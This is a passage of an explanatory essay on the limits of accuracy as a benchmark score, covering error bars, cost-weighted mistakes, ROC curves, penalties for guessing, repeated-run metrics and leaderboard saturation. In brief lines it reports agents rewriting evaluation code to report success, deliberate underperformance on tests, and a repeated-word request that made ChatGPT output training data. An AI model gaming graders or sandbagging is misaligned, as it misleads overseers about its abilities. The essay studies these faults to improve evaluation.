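# Accuracy as a summary of AI model quality: the case against it and the case for reporting several measures

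## What an accuracy score records and why people keep objecting to it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same set to several AI systems and usually report one figure for each system, its accuracy, which is the share of questions or tasks it got right. For agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, people tend to call this figure the success rate. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores.

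Accuracy scores matter outside research. Companies quote them when they launch a model, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including those for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Critics have objected to accuracy as a summary of a system's quality since at least the 1990s, and they have repeated the objection with each new kind of benchmark.

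### A benchmark of five questions

Suppose that two systems take this very small test.

| Question | Answer key | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 6? | 102 | 102 (right) | 102 (right) |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra (right) | "I don't know" (wrong) |
| In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | 1989 (right) | 1989 (right) |
| Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide (right) | Carbon dioxide (right) |
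| How much paracetamol may a healthy adult take in a day, at most? | 4 grams | 40 grams (wrong) | 4 grams (right) |

Each system got four out of five right, so both have an accuracy of 80% and would tie on a leaderboard. System B lost its point by abstaining (declining to answer), while System A lost its point by recommending ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller. The score doesn't show this difference because the marking turned every answer into a 1 or a 0, and accuracy is the average of those.

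Real benchmarks differ from this one mainly in size. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, where the problem is to name the digit and the metric is accuracy. Current methods reach about 99.87%. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning that the best systems all score near the ceiling and differ too little to rank.

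### How far chance can move the score

A different 100 questions on the same subject would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the usual measure of how different. For questions marked simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the accuracy written as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A system with 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The customary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 84% to 96%. With 90% on 1,000 questions the standard error is just under 1 point and the interval runs from about 88% to 92%. Ten times as many questions make the error only about three times smaller, because n sits under the square root.

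If a second system on the leaderboard scores 95%, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. On 100 questions that is 3.7 points, so a 5-point lead could well be luck. On 1,000 questions it is 1.2 points, and luck is an unlikely explanation. When both systems took the same test, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. This is more precise because systems tend to get the same questions wrong, which cancels part of the noise.

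The formula treats the questions as independent random draws from a much larger pool, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage will miss several at once. When Miller allowed for this grouping on real results, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. The formula is also unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper whose title refers to the central limit theorem, the result behind the 1.96 rule, advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions. A system that answered all 20 correctly would have a standard error of exactly zero by the formula, which is not credible. The interval above for 100 questions is therefore only a rough guide.

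Even a narrow interval supports only one kind of inference, from these questions to others of the same sort. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, that inference is justified if the test data are independent of the models, are drawn independently from a single population, and are numerous enough. Inferring that a model is good at vision because it reads these digits takes further assumptions, which have to be defended. They concern what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite dataset can have construct validity for an ability as broad as "language understanding".

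### Why accuracy became the headline figure

The habit of judging AI models by accuracy began with a funding problem. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had a small budget for speech recognition and had supervised its AI grants loosely for decades. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a programme manager named Allen Sears proposed in 1985 that teams compete to transcribe a recording none of them had worked with, and that the grant go to the team with the most words right. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams competing, it beat the rule-based system decisively. Everyone knew the measure was crude, since it gave trivial words the same weight as those essential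 to a sentence's meaning, but it settled a dispute that years of qualitative argument had left open.

Accuracy is also quick to measure. Once an answer key exists, a computer can do the marking, and Raji and colleagues note that speech and translation researchers went from getting results "twice a year" to getting them every hour. Outsiders can follow the figure without training. A public task with a known target also gives newcomers a clear goal, and *More than Marketing?* (2024) credits the early benchmarks of DARPA and IBM with lowering the barriers to entry. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) is about what benchmarks cause the field to miss, but even it grants that shared metrics made progress comparable across laboratories and easier for funders to understand. Critics seldom mention that a single agreed figure also keeps developers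 from picking the measure that favours them. A developer who can choose among ten measures can usually find one on which its own model wins.

There is some evidence that accuracy rankings hold beyond the test that produced them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay that accepts nearly all of the standard criticisms, cites examples from image recognition. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers then built a deliberately noisy dataset called ImageNot, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same order again. The accuracies themselves do not carry over from one dataset to another, but the finding that one model beats another often has. This defence is weaker for language models, because they train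 on much of the internet and one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than its rival did.

By 2020 accuracy was the most common metric by a wide margin. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,298 benchmark datasets in the public repository Papers with Code. Accuracy was reported for 38% of them, and in 83.1% of those cases it was the only main metric. Some of the underlying papers will have reported more than was entered in the repository, but most readers saw the repository's leaderboards. Koch and Peterson recall that early machine-learning papers often plotted a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the number of training examples and so favors methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced it.

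### A wrong number and an incomplete number

People make two different objections to accuracy scores, and they often run them together.

One objection is that the number is wrong. Suppose System B had seen the five questions and their answers during training, a fault called leakage or contamination. Its 80% would then partly reflect memory. Or suppose the answer key gave 1998 for the fall of the Berlin Wall, so that both systems lost a point for a correct answer. Such faults can last for years. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how several versions of Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements used in many papers, circulated with different values for the same flowers, so accuracies measured on Iris were not necessarily comparable.

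An agent's accuracy score can be too high or too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists cases in which agents rewrote the evaluation code so that it reported success, and others in which a time limit stopped agents that were on their way to a solution. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises that when a task has 0% success over many trials, evaluators should suspect a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable.

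The other objection is that the number is right and incomplete. Nothing is wrong with the tie between System A and System B as arithmetic. It just leaves out things that a buyer would want to know:

- **Confidence.** A user would like to know whether System A was as sure of 40 grams as it was of 102. Calibration is the match between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right.
- **Consistency.** One run cannot show whether the same system would give the same answers tomorrow.
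- **Cost.** An agent may reach a higher success rate through long runs and repeated retries, while another does slightly worse for far less money and time, a trade-off that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) sets out.
- **Harm.** A wrong capital city and a wrong dose each cost one point.
- **Who bears the errors.** Take a system with 90% on 1,000 questions, 900 of them in standard English and 100 in a regional dialect. It could have 846 right in the first group and 54 in the second, which is 94% for one set of users and 54% for the other.

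Reporting more measures answers the second objection but does not, by itself, answer the first. If the test answers leaked, a calibration score from the same questions is contaminated too, and if the answer key is faulty, so is every measure that depends on it. An exact record of what an agent spent doesn't make its score valid if it spent the money tampering with the grader. Fixing the test doesn't answer the second objection either, because a clean test still produces the tie. A few additional measures do help check the test. For example, if a model's score collapses when the questions are reworded, memorisation becomes a likely explanation.

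Some faults don't fit neatly into either category. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy because it had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Even if all the labels and arithmetic were correct, the score would still mislead a hospital that wanted to find untreated patients. This is a failure of construct validity, and fixing it requires a better test.

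### The objection since the 1990s

The earliest dated objections concern classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. In *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) objected to ranking classifiers by accuracy. Practice changed little afterward. Looking back over some twenty years of machine learning, Japkowicz described a de facto routine in which researchers pick a metric, "often accuracy", and run their methods on a set of standard datasets.

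Around 2020, criticism focused on language leaderboards. That year saw the release of CheckList, a method for testing language models skill by skill, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument that what leaderboards measure differs from what practitioners value. Santy and Bhattacharya (2021), in *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards*, illustrated this difference with machine translation. A translator that runs on a phone has to be small and use little energy. Live subtitles have to appear quickly and not keep changing. In a police interview or a court, the system should decline to translate when it is unsure, and a tool that assists human translators should offer varied suggestions. One quality score cannot show which system is best for each of these uses. Santy and Bhattacharya also conceded that model size is easy to report but fluency is harder because it often needs human judges.

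From 2022, the objection shaped broad evaluations of language models, most visibly HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which reports several metrics side by side. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers extended it to agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that a single success metric does not show whether agents behave consistently, withstand disturbances, fail predictably and keep their errors within bounds. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, most public agent leaderboards still rank by one outcome score.

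Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compiled the fullest catalogue of these complaints. Their review covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the shortcomings of benchmarks, and sorts the complaints into nine groups. The right-hand column below relates each group to the distinction between wrong and incomplete numbers, which the review does not use to arrange them.

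| Fault named in the review | An instance it gives | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection, annotation and documentation | Noisy human labelling | Wrong |
| Weak construct validity | Fairness tests that leave "stereotype" undefined | Does not support the claim made with it |
| Sociocultural context | No benchmarks for the tasks clinicians most wanted | Incomplete |
| Narrow diversity and scope | Mostly text, and for safety almost only English | Incomplete |
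| Commercial roots | Scores as marketing | Indirect: discourages self-criticism |
| Rigging and gaming | Leaked answers; deliberate underperformance | Wrong |
| Dubious community vetting | A test spreads because a popular model came with it | Indirect: poor choice of test |
| Rapid development and saturation | Models reach 100% | No longer separates systems |
| Unknown unknowns | A request to repeat "poem" forever made ChatGPT output training data | Incomplete |

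More than half of the publications date from 2023 or later. This partly reflects growing concern and partly the growth of the field, because the number of new benchmarks rose steeply in the same years. The collection cannot show how often benchmarks fail, because the review started from the paper by Raji and colleagues, itself a critique, followed citations from there, and kept only work that was mainly critical. Papers that merely use a benchmark and find it adequate were excluded. The collection does show that people in fields as different as cybersecurity, linguistics and economics have arrived at overlapping complaints. The review recommends safeguards against contamination and gaming, and recommends that evaluators report errors and unintended consequences alongside performance.

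## Arguments from theory: what an average of right and wrong leaves out

Most of the complaints in that review concern problems with particular benchmarks. Some objections to accuracy can be made without a benchmark, by comparing two imaginary systems and showing with a little arithmetic that a user would be worse off with the one that scores higher.

### Mistakes that cost different amounts

A clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 10 have a certain disease. A program that calls every patient healthy classifies 990 of them correctly, an accuracy of 99%. A blood test that finds 8 of the 10 ill patients and raises 40 false alarms classifies 8 + 950 = 958 correctly, an accuracy of 95.8%. The program is more accurate, but the test is better if the clinic considers a missed case 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed case as 100, the program's errors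 total 10 × 100 = 1,000, while the test's total 2 × 100 + 40 = 240.

In their 1998 case against accuracy, Provost and colleagues ran standard learning algorithms on benchmark datasets and compared the resulting classifiers using ROC analysis. They concluded that the results cast serious doubt on studies that had used accuracy to choose the best algorithm. Provost and Fawcett explain in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that ranking classifiers by accuracy assumes that the classes are about equally common and will stay so, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Neither assumption holds for a common use of classifiers, sifting many ordinary cases for a few unusual ones. In fraud detection, ordinary cases commonly outnumber fraudulent ones by 100 to 1, and researchers in other fields have reported ratios above a million to 1. The two kinds of mistake also often differ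 in seriousness. For example, calling a poisonous mushroom edible is much worse than calling an edible one poisonous.

The expected cost per patient is

cost = P(ill) × (1 − TP) × cost of a miss + P(healthy) × FP × cost of a false alarm

where TP, the true positive rate, is the share of ill patients that the classifier finds, and FP, the false positive rate, is the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. The blood test has a TP of 0.8 and an FP of 40/990, about 0.04. If both costs are 1, the formula reduces to the share of patients misjudged, which is 1 minus the accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a cost calculation in which someone has set the two costs equal and has taken the share of ill patients from whatever the test set happened to contain. That share matters a good deal. With 5% of patients ill instead of 1%, the same blood test would have an accuracy of 95.2% and the do-nothing program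 95%.

An ROC graph (receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection theory) shows a classifier's behaviour separately from the costs and the class sizes. Each classifier is a point, with FP on the horizontal axis and TP on the vertical. A classifier that never raises an alarm is at the bottom left, one that flags everybody is at the top right, and a perfect one is at the top left. Random guessing falls on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Many classifiers produce a score, and the user sets the threshold it must reach to count as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. The points for all possible thresholds form the ROC curve.

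Suppose the clinic can also run its blood test at a less strict threshold, where it finds all 10 ill patients but raises 200 false alarms.

| Rule | Ill patients found | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 20 | If a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone healthy | 0 | 0 | 99% | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Strict threshold | 8 | 40 | 95.8% | 42 | 80 | 240 |
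| Lax threshold | 10 | 200 | 80% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Calling everyone healthy is the best rule if a miss is less than 5 times as bad as a false alarm. The strict threshold is best if a miss is between 5 and 80 times as bad, and the lax threshold is best above 80. For the clinic with the 100-to-1 ratio, ranking the three rules by accuracy reverses their correct order.

Provost and Fawcett express this geometrically. Points on the graph with the same expected cost lie on a straight line. Its slope is the cost of a false alarm times the share of healthy patients, divided by the cost of a miss times the share of ill ones. For the clinic, the slope is 99 when the two errors cost the same and 0.99 when a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The best classifier is the last point that a line of the given slope touches as it moves toward the top left. The points that are best for some slope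 are the corners of the convex hull, the outer boundary of the set.

A classifier inside the hull is never the best choice. For example, a third threshold that finds 9 ill patients with 160 false alarms beats the lax threshold only if a miss is less harmful than 40 false alarms, and beats the strict one only if a miss is more harmful than 120. Both conditions can't hold, so the clinic can reject this threshold without knowing how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

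The hull does not identify a single best classifier. Provost and Fawcett concede that an ROC graph alone is a poor way to choose one, since a classifier is plainly better than another only if its curve is higher everywhere. People who wanted a clear ranking soon went back to a single number. *AUC* (2003) argues that the area under the ROC curve is a better measure than accuracy for comparing learning algorithms, partly because accuracy ignores the probability estimates that most classifiers produce. The area equals the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It has the advantage of not changing with the share of ill patients, but it includes performance at thresholds that no clinic would use.

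*ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, a discussion on the machine-learning site hunch.net, raises two technical objections to ROC measures. One contributor suspects that the convex hull of the ROC curve is unstable, because it takes the best result at each point and so could change a good deal with a different set of test examples. The other objection is that the area under the curve is defined only for a whole set of examples, whereas accuracy can be calculated for each one.

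For much of modern AI, the better reply is that the assumptions behind accuracy are sometimes close to true. Algebra benchmarks have no rare class, and one wrong answer to an equation is about as useless as another. The argument is much stronger for a general assistant that also gives out drug doses. But nobody has a list of how serious each of that assistant's mistakes would be, so a developer who replaced accuracy with expected loss would have to invent the weights, and could choose ones that favor its own model.

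### Why guessing pays

Unlike the clinic's test, a language model can decline to answer, as System B did in the five-question test, losing a point by doing so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Observation 1) that declining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong marking.

The expected mark for any answer equals the probability the model assigns to that answer being right. At least one of the possible answers is right, so these probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be greater than zero. The expected mark for abstaining is zero, so there is always some answer that does better than abstaining, however unsure the model is. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A date picked at random has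 about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a benchmark even a random guess would have a higher expected mark than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this marking is in ten benchmarks featured on four influential leaderboards. Nine mark answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (faults in real software for the model to fix) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an honest "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with invented facts may get 5 or 6. The survey is decent evidence about the scores that get the most attention, but ten benchmarks chosen for their prominence cannot represent all benchmarks. Kalai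 and colleagues themselves mention a bias test within HELM where "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

The effect is large for two real OpenAI models in the journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
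|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many false answers. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the original comparison because it declined to answer more often, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

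The remedy is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is greater than zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the examiner wants models to answer only above some confidence t, then L/(1 + L) has to equal t, and solving for L gives

L = t / (1 − t)

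A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds, and the journal version has the right figure.)

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions, all correctly, and abstains on the other 40. A second model gives the same 60 right answers, guesses at the other 40, and gets 4 of those right.

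| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for an error | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

The two models tie at a threshold of 0.1 because one in ten guesses was right. At higher thresholds, the guessing model's score quickly falls below the other's. An evaluator can also keep accuracy and report errors separately, as the AA-Omniscience test does with its hallucination rate.

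Calibration error is a poor substitute for either. Humanity's Last Exam reports it alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, familiar from American and Indian entrance examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the examiner should state the penalty in each question, so that the model can take it into account. They argue that otherwise there is no correct penalty to choose, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented load limit for a lift. A model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another, but if the question states the penalty, one model can in principle be the best under all of them.

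A test of this on SimpleQA used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To guard against made-up answers, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
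| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer looking at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, and one looking at the penalised score would adopt it for all four. This difference comes mostly from the penalty itself, rather than from telling the models about it. Even when the question didn't mention the penalty, the safeguard improved the penalised score every time. Stating the penalty raised the scores of the unprotected models, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, which suggests that they adjusted to it somewhat. But the adjustment was too small, since at stated penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than a program that always abstained.

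The sharpest challenge to the proposal concerns whether models can follow a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line in place and by 5.5 points without it.

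An abstention rate of 91% leaves little room for a rise, as Moon acknowledges, but the rates of four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions barely changed either. On up to 40% of the questions, depending on the version, a model made decisions that are hard to reconcile with fixed beliefs, such as declining at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one. Most of the models' caution was a response to the wording, but an examiner who saw only the 91% would probably have praised them for it.

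Moon then had a separate program, instead of the model, decide whether to answer or abstain. The program compared the model's estimated chance of being right with the threshold, after correcting that estimate against questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the program let through answers to 46% of the questions and the score rose clearly. At 0.75, the gain was too small to be sure of. When Moon made the correction on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the result at 0.75 was worse than always abstaining.

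None of this affects Observation 1, which is about how marks add up, not what models do. But it does weaken the claim that stating the rule will be enough, at least for small models. Moon tested nothing above 32 billion parameters, and the four frontier models in the journal paper did abstain more as the threshold rose. Training may also close the gap. Moon trained one open model to follow thresholds, but it failed at values it had not seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success. Its method varies the target on a schedule during training, because the size of the reward alone had done little to make the model distinguish between targets. The resulting single model behaves differently at different targets.

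Accuracy can also be defended as a fair measure of each model's knowledge if the test instructs every model to guess, because no model then loses marks by abstaining. The figures for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini under that instruction show that this works. A buyer still can't use the score to predict how the models will behave without the instruction, but penalised scores with a stated confidence threshold have a similar weakness because, as Kalai and colleagues admit, users rarely include a threshold in their questions.

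The proof also doesn't show that accuracy scores make models hallucinate. It establishes what a score-maximising model should do, but the claim also assumes that developers choose models by their scores, which the survey of benchmarks supports only indirectly. GPT-5-mini fits this claim poorly, since OpenAI released it for the sake of fewer errors even though it scored lower than o4-mini on a well-known test.

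### Repeated attempts at the same task

Suppose one model always solves 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while another solves each task 80% of the time. Both have an expected accuracy of 80%. Evaluators distinguish such models with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does.

If a model solves a given task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k succeed with probability p × p × … × p, or p^k. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the tasks gives

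- accuracy = average of p
- pass^k = average of p^k
- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the steady model, p is 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on the rest. Raising 1 or 0 to a power changes nothing, so all three measures are 80% for any k. For the erratic model, pass^5 is 0.8^5, about 33%, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, about 99.97%. A third model that always solves 60 tasks and solves the other 40 half the time scores between the other two on both pass^5 and pass@5.

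| Model | Accuracy | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 80 tasks always, 20 never | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mixed: 60 tasks always, 40 half the time | 80% | 61% | 99% |
| Erratic: every task 80% of the time | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |

The steady and erratic models are the two extremes. Since p^k is never larger than p, pass^k cannot exceed accuracy. It is lowest when every task has the same p, because the curve of p^k bends upward and spreading the same average unevenly over the tasks can only raise the average of p^k. With an accuracy of 80%, pass^5 can therefore be anything from 33% to 80%, and pass@5 anything from 80% to 99.97%. Finding out how far apart the figures are for real models requires repeated runs.

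Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5, the chance that all 5 runs succeed, is 56/252, or 22%. In general, with c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. Raising 8/10 to the fifth power instead gives 33%. That method overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky count raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. The matching estimate of pass@5, the chance that at least one of 5 runs succeeds, is 1 minus the share of choices that contain only failures. With only two failures, every choice of 5 runs includes a success, so the estimate is 100%.

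Measuring pass^5 requires at least five runs of every task, which is expensive for agents that work for hours. But two runs can already show the difference between the two models, because the steady one fails the same 20 tasks both times, while the erratic one fails about 20 each time, with only about 4 in common.

Accuracy and pass^k suit different uses. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers who each send one request, spread evenly over the 100 tasks. Both models will satisfy about 800 of them, so accuracy is the figure the company needs. Pass^5 also does not describe a job made up of five different steps. If the steps are a random selection from the 100 tasks, the steady model completes all five 32% of the time, because one of its 20 impossible tasks is likely to turn up, and the erratic model does so 33% of the time. The difference between the models matters when the same task recurs,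 as when a firm has an agent process the same kind of refund every day. The firm can learn which refunds the steady model gets wrong and give those to a person, but it cannot predict when the erratic model will fail.

Being erratic can even be an advantage. If a computer can check the result, as when a program must pass tests, the user can rerun the erratic model until it succeeds and solve nearly every task. Without a checker, the user can run it five times and take the majority answer, which will be right at least 94% of the time for questions with one correct answer. Rerunning the steady model never gets it past 80%. Pass@k is therefore worth reporting to people who can retry and recognise success, but it can badly mislead others.

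### Users who want different things

Even a user who runs every task once and regards all errors as equal may not want the most accurate model, as the different uses of machine translation showed. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) explains this using the economic concept of utility, the benefit that someone gets from a product. For the analysis, it treats a leaderboard as a consumer too, one whose utility depends only on a model's rank, and compares that utility with the utility of practitioners, the people who build things with language models.

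"Utility Is in the Eye of the User" identifies three differences between how practitioners and leaderboards value a model. Any improvement in accuracy helps a practitioner, but it counts on a leaderboard only if it moves the model up a place. Leaderboards also ignore the model's size, energy use and response time, which are burdens for a practitioner. Finally, a practitioner benefits if the model copes with unfamiliar or hostile input and serves every group of users equally well, but these qualities affect its rank only if the test set covers them. GPT-3 showed in 2020 why size matters. It had the best results on several tasks, but with 175 billion parameters it was far too large for most researchers to run or reproduce.

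Two buyers can reasonably prefer different models if a right answer is worth more to one than to the other. Suppose a large model has an accuracy of 92% and costs 5 cents per request, and a small one has an accuracy of 85% and costs half a cent. For a shop that sorts customer emails, a right answer might be worth 10 cents. The large model then yields a net 9.2 − 5 = 4.2 cents per request, and the small one 8.5 − 0.5 = 8 cents. For a law firm that values a right answer at a dollar, the large model yields a net 87 cents and the small one 84.5. The two models break even when a right answer is worth about 64 cents, because the large model's 7 extra right answers per 100 requests then cover its extra cost of $4.50.

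Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoid formulas this specific because nobody knows the true utility of every practitioner. They assume only that more of a good quality never makes anyone worse off. It follows that if one model is at least as good as another in every respect, all users can agree on it. If each is better at something, some possible user will prefer the first and another will prefer the second, so no single ranking can satisfy both. The ROC graph has the same structure, with false alarms and missed cases in place of price and accuracy.

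They also argue that leaderboards influence which models researchers build. In their hypothetical example, a simple word-counting model gets 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the best large model 92%. Plenty of people might want a light model with about 85%, but few researchers have a reason to build one because it would not top the leaderboard. On the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they observed that most submitted models were large and scored above 85%. This evidence is suggestive at most, since researchers might have submitted large models to any leaderboard in those years because large models worked best.

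Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves provide much of the reply to their argument. People built cheaper models without any encouragement from leaderboards, because lower costs were reason enough. DistilBERT was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it was based on and kept 97% of its language understanding. The SNLI leaderboard listed model sizes, though it did not rank by them, and another leaderboard, StereoSet, ranked models by how unbiased they were. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accordingly propose a modest remedy, in which leaderboards would keep accuracy as one column among several, require developers to report size, speed and energy use, and let each visitor weight the columns to produce a personal ranking.

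A further defence of accuracy is that it is in every user's interest, other things being equal, and is hard for a user to measure alone. Users can find prices on the provider's website and time a few replies themselves, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy may simply be supplying the information they can't easily get. This argument works well for leaving out price and speed but poorly for leaving out fairness. A buyer cannot look up how a model performs for speakers of a regional dialect, while the evaluator already has the marked answers and could often break them down by group with little extra work.

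Arithmetic of this kind proves that accuracy can mislead, but not how often it does, because whoever builds an example chooses its numbers, such as the clinic's 100-to-1 cost ratio or the model's success rate of exactly 80% on every task. If the more accurate of two real systems is usually also more careful, steadier and fairer, a buyer who looks only at accuracy will seldom regret it. With o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the more accurate system was clearly not the more careful one, but a single pair can't show how often this happens.

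## Studies of leaderboards: when the top scores can no longer be told apart

A buyer can use accuracy to choose between models only if their scores differ by more than chance would explain, and at the top of many leaderboards they no longer do. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the five best models in one snapshot all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so first and fifth place were five problems apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) gathered such snapshots for 60 benchmarks to find out how common these near-ties are and which benchmarks tend to have them.

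The researchers started from 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports used 190 benchmarks, and a search of highly cited papers added only two more. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, clear marking rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. Benchmarks from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of those reports. The researchers then added some benchmarks of scarce kinds, such as multilingual ones. The final set is a fair sample of the tests that companies quote, but not of benchmarks in general.

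Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 benchmark properties that might affect saturation, including release date, number of questions, number of citations, languages, who wrote the questions, whether the questions follow a template, whether the answers are public, and any known faults. They used these properties to test six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate sooner.

### The saturation index

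The study measures each tie with an index calculated from the best model's score (s₁), the fifth-best model's score (s₅), and the number of questions (n). Both scores are written as fractions.

1. Replace n with a smaller "effective size", n^0.5, which is the square root of n.
2. Calculate the standard error of the gap between first and fifth: SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5 ).
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
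4. The index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when first and fifth tie exactly and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

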